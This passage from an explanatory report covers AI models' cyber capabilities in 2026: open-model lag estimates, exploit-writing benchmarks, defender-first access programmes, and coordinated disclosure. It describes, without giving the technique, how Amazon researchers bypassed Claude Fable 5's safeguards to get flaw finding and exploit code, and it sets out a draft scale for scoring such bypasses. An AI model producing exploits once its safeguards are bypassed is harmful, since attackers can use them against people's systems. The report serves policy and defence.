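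AISI estimated how far each open model lagged by finding the older closed model it matched. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, which put it four to seven months behind. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

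The most recent estimate, from 16 October, is in *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI. It puts GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed models. Because the groups use different tests, their estimates don't establish that the gap has widened since July, but they give no sign that it has closed.

A lag in months can hide large differences between tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The model finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in 1 of 10 attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Yet Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best US models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting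 the attacks.

The difference was even greater in writing exploits. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether models can write exploits for 41 already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model is scored on how many of 16 steps it completes, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Even the last step leaves the attacker inside the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The scores below date from spring and summer 2026.

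| Model | How people could get it | When tested | Average score | Flaws where it could run any code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted partners only | May | 62% (9.90 of 16) | 21 of 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | May | 34% (5.51 of 16) | 2 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights announced for late July | July | 32% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | July | 24% | Not given |

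The May figures, which The Decoder reports, come from runs with occasional human hints. Without hints, Mythos Preview's score fell only slightly, to 9.55, and GPT-5.5's fell to 4.30. The July figures are from UK AISI and CAISI, whose set-up may have differed, so the two-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 means little. Later figures vary even for the same model. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, OpenAI's own table gave Mythos Preview 74.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.5%. The difference in the last column of the table is much harder to attribute to differences in testing, because in the July assessment the best US models could exploit an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run any code they chose, and Kimi K3 could do so for none.

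The scores also show that other companies can catch up with a developer long before open models do. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) made this point within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, when GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. A rival's closed model has its own safeguards, so it doesn't give everyone the ability, but attackers then need to get past only the weaker of the two companies' safeguards.

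Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated from public evidence that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), based mostly on tests of writing exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Companies that used it reported many more serious flaws in April and May, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme, cites evaluations in which GLM-5.2 did well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at finding flaws, at half the cost.

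If that is right, refusing to write a difficult exploit withholds much more from an attacker than refusing to look for flaws. It also does less harm to defenders, who can often repair a flaw without an exploit.

### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how much a single bypass of an AI model's safeguards mattered. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and given the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

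Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the White House about the matter. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone.

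The administration acted on national security grounds. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that it feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. It was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. These concerns were serious because Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. An outside company had got past at least some of those safeguards within three days.

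According to people familiar with the matter, Amazon was concerned that Fable would write proofs of concept, which can show attackers how to get into a system. Even a simple repair shows an attacker where the flaw is. The government also had no agreed standard for judging whether this bypass was a minor lapse or the first sign of a larger failure. Unlike a government order, an exploit couldn't be withdrawn once someone had built it.

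Over the weekend, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter of protest to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had just over 40 signatures on Sunday evening, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reports, and later nearly 150, including security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that the behaviour amounted to secure code review, which other models could also do, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi 2.7. They wanted rules to be based on scientific evidence and to restrict AI no more than public safety requires. Stamos added that Fable could not find every flaw in the Linux kernel if given the whole kernel, and that Amazon had not claimed it could.

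SC Media also quotes critics of the letter. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought its statements contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The letter says both that the order took away the defenders' best model and that many other models could do the same things. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if they refer to different tasks. Fable might be no better than its rivals at the routine review in Amazon's report and much better at harder defensive tasks. But then the government had reason to ask whether the bypass also worked for the harder tasks.

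Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, gave the most detailed defence of Fable after Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had simply requested ordinary repair work, and she calls help with it the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She compares the order with 2013 export rules on "intrusion software", whose broad wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She also predicts that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence.

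Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same demonstration exploit. This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the bypass. According to Moussouris, the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. Tasks that many models can solve can't be used to test whether the bypass also unlocked abilities that only Fable had.

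The government allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the new classifier raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

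Moussouris was therefore wrong that the behaviour couldn't be blocked, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. Anthropic later moved some way towards her position by relaxing its limits on searching source code.

### Scoring a bypass by what else is available

The government and Anthropic might have settled the June dispute sooner if they had used a shared measure of how severe a bypass is. In July Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft scores each bypass on four axes.

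| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to get from the bypass to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
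| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the bypass | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow bypass has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to close the bypass.

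If a bypass provides no capability gain, the scoring stops and it gets level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer would score zero.

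If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass that led to Fable being taken off the market would also score zero on this measure. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives this result, but the reasoning is sound because a safeguard on one model can't stop attackers from getting the same help elsewhere.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as available elsewhere. Suppose two companies' models can both write a difficult exploit but refuse to. Each company can then count the other's model as an existing tool and rate a bypass of its own safeguards as harmless, even though an attacker would need a bypass to get the exploit from either model. The comparison should include only what open models can do and what other closed models will do with their safeguards on. This matters less for Amazon's findings, since the open model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce them.

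Because of the first axis, a bypass's score falls as open models improve. A bypass that would have been rated critical in spring may score zero by winter. The flaws it helps attackers find are as dangerous as before, but attackers can now get the same help from open models, so defenders have to rely on patching instead of refusals.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Stricter refusals in Fable or Astra would do little to slow some attacks, because the attackers have other tools. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. Open models can also help attackers exploit flaws that a patch has already revealed. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received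 the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

The argument fails where the other tools are worse. In July, an attacker using the best closed models could have exploited about half of the V8 flaws to run arbitrary code, but would have been unable to exploit any of them that way after switching to Kimi K3. More skilled attackers could make up some of the difference by hand, but that again takes time.

Even if refusals only delay attackers, they help if defenders use the delay. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws and fixed them in Firefox 150, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. When an open model reaches the same level, attackers won't be able to use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update. In the hospital example, the patch was installed 77 days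 after the flaw was discovered, which fits within even a four-month lead if the search starts early enough.

Open models eventually catch up with each advance in closed models. Refusals can therefore keep each new ability from most attackers for some months, but not for good. If maintainers repair nothing in those months, attackers with an open model will find the same flaws still there.

The lead is also wasted if defenders can't use the stronger model during that time. The June order was meant to keep Mythos-class abilities from hostile users, but it also cut the vetted defenders off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. GLM-5.2 also came out in June.

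## Giving defenders the strongest models first

Defender-first access uses the lead that closed models have over open ones. The public version of a model refuses the most dangerous cyber work, while chosen defenders get a version that does this work and use that version to repair their software. Refusals then have to hold only until the repairs are in place. The head start must be long enough for defenders to find the flaws, write the patches and get users to install them.

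### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and chose the members itself. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic, received Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because, according to its May update *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

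After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

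These are the companies' own counts, and Anthropic could give few details while most of the flaws were unpatched. Some severity ratings are probably too high, since reviewers who checked a sample of the model's serious findings in open-source code confirmed the severity of only 62%. Mozilla's figure is more reliable because it counts flaws that Mozilla fixed.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*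 (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

If only 200 organisations can have a model, it makes sense to choose those whose repairs protect the most people. But that rule would exclude the file-sharing company in the hospital example if only a few hundred hospitals used its program.

### Verifying defenders who apply

In February, OpenAI began letting individuals verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and invited some security teams to apply for more permissive models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The first organisations it named were mostly large banks and security companies, including Citi, Goldman Sachs and CrowdStrike (OpenAI, *Accelerating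 the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how approval changed what users could get in May. When asked to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test program to run it on, but still refused to try the exploit on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, agreed to try it on a live system. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable.

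The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one tier, which let approved users of Opus and Sonnet models do some high-risk dual-use work. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into it and created three tiers (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table gives the rules in late 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages.

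| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Strongest model with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Confirming and ranking flaws, responding to incidents, analysing malware | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
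| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, testing patches | GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

An unpaid maintainer can therefore use Anthropic's strongest public-era model to confirm a flaw, but can't get the equivalent from OpenAI, because Daybreak Blue approval alone does not relax the safeguards on either Astra model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept tasks under Blue, but most Blue users can't now get that performance.

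An individual applying for Defense Access shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and proof of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. OpenAI also verifies identity, but its published criteria are broader and include the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally.

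Approved users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and blocks any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI forbids testing systems without their owners' permission.

Some defenders can now benefit from a restricted model without direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a customer can't steer the model towards writing an exploit. A list of flaws in widely used open-source code would still help an attacker, so Anthropic also has to know who its customers are.

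### What Mosk measured

The partners' reports don't show what would have happened without Mythos Preview. Mosk tries to estimate this from 177,104 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. He studies the twelve Glasswing launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

Comparing these firms before and after April would mix the effect of Mythos Preview with the effects of other changes, such as improvements in other AI models. Mosk therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the growth at firms without access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monthly disclosures rise from 20 to 60 at a firm with access and from 4 to 6 at a firm without it. The first firm's disclosures have tripled, while the second's have grown by half. Access would then account for a doubling, provided that the first firm's disclosures would otherwise have grown by half as well.

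Mosk's main equation does this for all the firms at once:

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β*(*Glasswing*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ) + *ε*ᵢₜ

*N*ᵢₜ is the number of flaws that firm *i* disclosed in month *t*. The term *α*ᵢ removes lasting differences between firms, *δ*ₜ removes changes that affected every firm in the same month, and *ε*ᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. *Glasswing*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ equals one for a Glasswing firm once it has access and zero otherwise, so *β* measures the extra growth associated with access.

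The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could not use any of Anthropic's models. From October 2025 to September 2026, *β* is 0.784, an increase of about 120%. The Glasswing firms had each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, so the increase is about 36 more per firm per month. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Adding Russian firms barely changes the result, because the nine in the sample contribute only ten flaws.

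The median time from reserving a catalogue number to publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the new disclosures were not just a backlog. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as disclosures of memory errors, which AI models find most easily.

Mosk also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, but only up to May, because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. In the table, "uncertain" marks results that aren't statistically significant at the 5% level.

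| Outcome at Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% (uncertain) |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (uncertain) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (uncertain) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already under attack when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |

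### How far to trust the increase in disclosures

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers rather than choosing firms at random. By contrast, five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese firms' flaws. Difference-in-differences can adjust for such permanent differences, but it fails if the two groups would have grown at different rates anyway.

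Mosk found no significant difference in their trends before the launch, and when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. The equation could still exaggerate the result, because adding one to every count makes growth at firms with few flaws look smaller. But a second method, which models the counts directly, gives a larger increase, to about three times the expected number.

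It's harder to rule out the effect of other AI tools that arrived in the same weeks. Five of the 13 firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also on OpenAI's April list, and Chinese firms could use neither company's models. The increase relative to Chinese firms may therefore partly reflect access to American AI in general.

The smaller increase over non-Chinese firms fits that explanation, but a simpler possible explanation is that this comparison covers only the first two months of access, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller. The effect of Mythos Preview alone could lie between the two estimates or somewhat outside them.

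China also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and bars them from sharing the details with most foreign organisations. Because these rules date from 2021, they can explain why Chinese firms disclose less, but not why the gap widened in 2026. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened them around the launch. For instance, bodies independent of the vendors did not start publishing a larger share of the flaws.

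The data on who found the flaws fits less well with the claim that Mythos Preview caused the whole increase. The average Glasswing firm went from about 4 published internal discoveries a month to 32, which is strong evidence that its own staff had a better tool. But outside reports also roughly tripled, and internal discoveries explain only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Most of the extra outside reports came from people with no credited flaws in 2024. Some may have worked for other Glasswing members, but many were presumably using public models.

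Established outside researchers shifted from Glasswing firms' code to other companies' code. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected, judging by researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many as expected in other non-Chinese firms' code. The change per person is small, about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years among those who had concentrated on that code, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the shift is real, companies outside the programme gained some of the attention that its members no longer needed.

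### Repairs and attacks

So many discoveries could have slowed the firms' repairs. To check, Mosk used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and when the vendor fixes it. Glasswing firms seem to have become slightly faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass many of the fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to do so.

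These figures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's roughly 50 partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about one month. Even allowing for the larger group, most discoveries must have gone undisclosed at first. The firms could have fixed the disclosed flaws promptly while a large backlog of unfixed ones built up.

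The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited stayed about the same. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", and his counts could have missed a moderate rise or fall in the number of exploited flaws.

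The study shows that the extra disclosures did not bring a matching rise in attacks, though it doesn't show that defenders prevented any. The finding is useful because a standard prediction model rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds.

But an effect on attacks would have been hard to see so soon. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and they did not have Mythos Preview. Removing flaws that only a very strong model can find should matter most when attackers get such a model. Even then, the benefit will depend on whether users have installed the patches, which Mosk can't observe.

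### Who waits

All the launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. Two months later, BT became the first British company to confirm that it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). After the June export order, US organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back.

Defenders who join late can lose their head start. In the hospital example, the patch was installed 77 days after the flaw was found. If an open model had matched Mythos Preview on 7 August, four months after its announcement, a supplier that found the flaw on 7 April would have had 122 days, enough for the hospital to install the patch. A supplier that joined on 2 June and found the flaw that day would have had only 66 days, so attackers using the open model could have reached the hospital before it was patched. With a seven-month lead,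 the hospital would have been patched in time in either case.

Supporters of selective access can answer that a hospital doesn't need the model to benefit from it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the update protects every hospital that installs it, so giving Microsoft early access may help a small hospital more than giving the hospital access would. This argument is good when many organisations share the same software, but it doesn't apply to specialised programs from small suppliers or to mistakes in how a hospital has set up its own network.

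Anthropic's Defense Access now gives those suppliers a way to get access. A hospital without security staff would more likely hire a firm, which has to apply again for each service it offers because its own approval doesn't cover work for clients. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and the hospital then receives finished results that the firm's staff have checked. OpenAI has a similar partner programme for security vendors, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

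Chinese and Russian firms have no such route. One argument for excluding Chinese vendors is that the two-day reporting rule would give their government early knowledge of any flaw the model found in their products. But people in other countries also use Chinese routers and cameras, and Mosk notes that attackers exploit flaws in these devices to build large networks of infected machines. Attackers can use those networks against anyone, so leaving the flaws in place also puts at risk the countries whose firms do have access.

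### Who decides

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security vendors with access may be able to build products that their competitors can't match. Selective access also lets the AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release without restrictions, so their commercial interests and safety arguments both favour it.

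OpenAI raised the same worry in April, when it wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It turned to objective criteria and automatic identity checks, which work reasonably well for large numbers of low-risk users. But OpenAI still reviews organisations individually for its strongest models, and it doesn't guarantee access even to paying customers.

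Anthropic's published requirements are an improvement on choosing members privately and leaving most of them unnamed, because applicants can now see what evidence to supply. But a rejected applicant can only reapply to Anthropic, which may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations of its policies.

Governments could decide who gets access instead, but that might not be fairer to outsiders. Anthropic already reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, which leaves a foreign electric utility dependent on American officials. The June order went further and cut off every foreign defender at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The same demand could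 reasonably apply to Anthropic's own decisions about who gets Mythos.

### Stolen and misused accounts

A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and every new member creates another chance of theft. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of its access (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 18% with 200 members and above 99% with 5,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, so it has to plan for some thefts to succeed.

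One precaution is to make stolen credentials expire quickly. Attackers in two of Anthropic's misuse cases used stolen API keys for weeks. Anthropic now requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting them in that tier. Members will also need login methods that resist phishing. OpenAI checks that individual Daybreak users have hardware security keys.

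The tiers limit the damage from a successful theft. Defense Access is open to the most people, but it isn't meant for developing exploits. Red Team Access allows that work and requires much more, including background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network traffic.

These measures do less against approved users who misuse their own access. A qualified professional tester can still attack a system without permission. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but the model can't verify this during a conversation. The company normally keeps members' data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Because it knows who its members are, a ban is at least harder for them to evade than for anonymous users.

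### When the head start ends

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5-Cyber was already about as capable in May, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), but OpenAI restricted that model too. Defenders' head start ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without getting past strong safeguards.

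Repairs made before then, such as Mozilla's, remain useful. But programmers keep adding code, and a stronger model may find old flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each major advance.

Each head start puts the developer under pressure from customers who have to wait. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra to vetted Daybreak participants, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to frustrated users and promised broader access soon. A company under that pressure may end the head start when its customers lose patience, even if defenders haven't finished their repairs.

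More time to search would also be of limited use to defenders who already know of more flaws than they can fix. By June, Anthropic planned to gradually shift its support for Glasswing members from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

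## From a reported flaw to a released patch

A company can start repairing a flaw in its own code the day it finds it, but anyone who finds a flaw in other people's software has to tell its maintainers, convince them that the flaw is real and wait for them to act. Coordinated disclosure is the established way to report a flaw without also telling attackers. Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can check, report and patch them.

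### The steps of a disclosure

A finding begins as a candidate, which may be a crash or only a model's guess that an attacker could misuse some code. Because a model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist, the finder tries to reproduce the problem and checks whether someone has already fixed it. If the flaw is real, the finder rates its severity so that the people who have to fix it know how urgent it is.

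The finder then sends a private report to the software's maker or, for an open-source project, to its maintainers. A good report explains how to reproduce the flaw and suggests a patch. The report counts as acknowledged once the maintainers reply, even if they disagree with it. They may decide that outsiders can't reach the faulty code, or that the project never promised to protect against such an attack. Otherwise they write a patch, test it and release it.

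An advisory tells users which versions have the flaw and where to get the patch. It may come with a CVE record, a GitHub Security Advisory (a similar notice on the code-sharing site GitHub) or both. Some projects release the patch without any advisory. The finder publishes the full technical details last.

By convention, the finder publishes after 90 days even if no patch exists. Without a deadline, a software maker could leave a flaw in place indefinitely without telling its users. If the patch comes early, the finder publishes around 45 days after its release, which gives users time to install it. Anthropic's target is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

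In the hospital example, the researcher reported the flaw on 4 June, so the 90 days would have ended on 2 September. The company released its patch on 14 July, which would have moved publication to 28 August. The hospital installed the patch on 18 August, ten days before the details came out.

### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software since November 2025. Each flaw the company has reported or plans to report also has an entry in a ledger. While the flaw is secret, the entry contains a hash, a code calculated from the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text is unchanged.

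The latest count dates from 2 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave the same totals on 30 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share that got this far | Share that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | 83.2% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed | 5.8% |
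| Reported after the firms' review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed | 69.0% |
| Reported without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates | |
| All reports | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | 86.6% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports | 28.5% |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports | 87.6% |

Anthropic has reported only 31% of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed. Almost two thirds of its 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers without passing through the firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for the unchecked findings. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws were already known, or were problems that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, but many are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

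The shortage of reviewers has a bigger effect. Six firms review the candidates, and they haven't yet looked at five-sixths of them. While a finding waits, someone else may discover the same flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws on the ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases the delay only wasted effort, but an attacker could equally have found the flaws first.

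The 94.2% confirmation rate is encouraging, but it measures whether a flaw is real, not whether it is new or worth repairing. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated by about the end of August, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

The outside firms, by contrast, gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. Those cases come from the ledger, which probably includes few findings that the firms downgraded, because Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first. Maintainers also know things that Claude doesn't, such as how people normally set up the program. An overstated rating can push a minor flaw ahead of a serious one in a maintainer's queue.

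### Why 12% is not a failure rate

Many of the reports were too recent to have been patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). More than two thirds of the reports have gone out since then. The patched share has roughly doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%, even though new reports lower it.

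The patch count also probably misses some fixes. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the fix itself by having Claude search for it. The reported flaws that skipped outside review may also include false alarms, which need no patch.

A fairer test would count only reports more than 90 days old. The dashboard's headline figures don't separate these, but its earlier totals can be used to estimate a range. By the end of August, all 1,596 of the May reports were past 90 days. According to Garrity, the dashboard then counted 421 patches for all reports, old and new. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 26% of those flaws would have been patched. The true share was between 6% and 26%.

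Both limits are approximate. Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the May total was probably too high. Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws on the ledger, less than half the dashboard's figure. And 1,129 of the May reports had not been independently reviewed, so we can't tell how many of the unpatched ones described flaws that needed fixing.

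Still, some serious flaws have gone unrepaired for too long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the 90-day deadline by mid-November and remained undisclosed. Anthropic gave the maintainers another 30 days. It did not say how many reports were involved.

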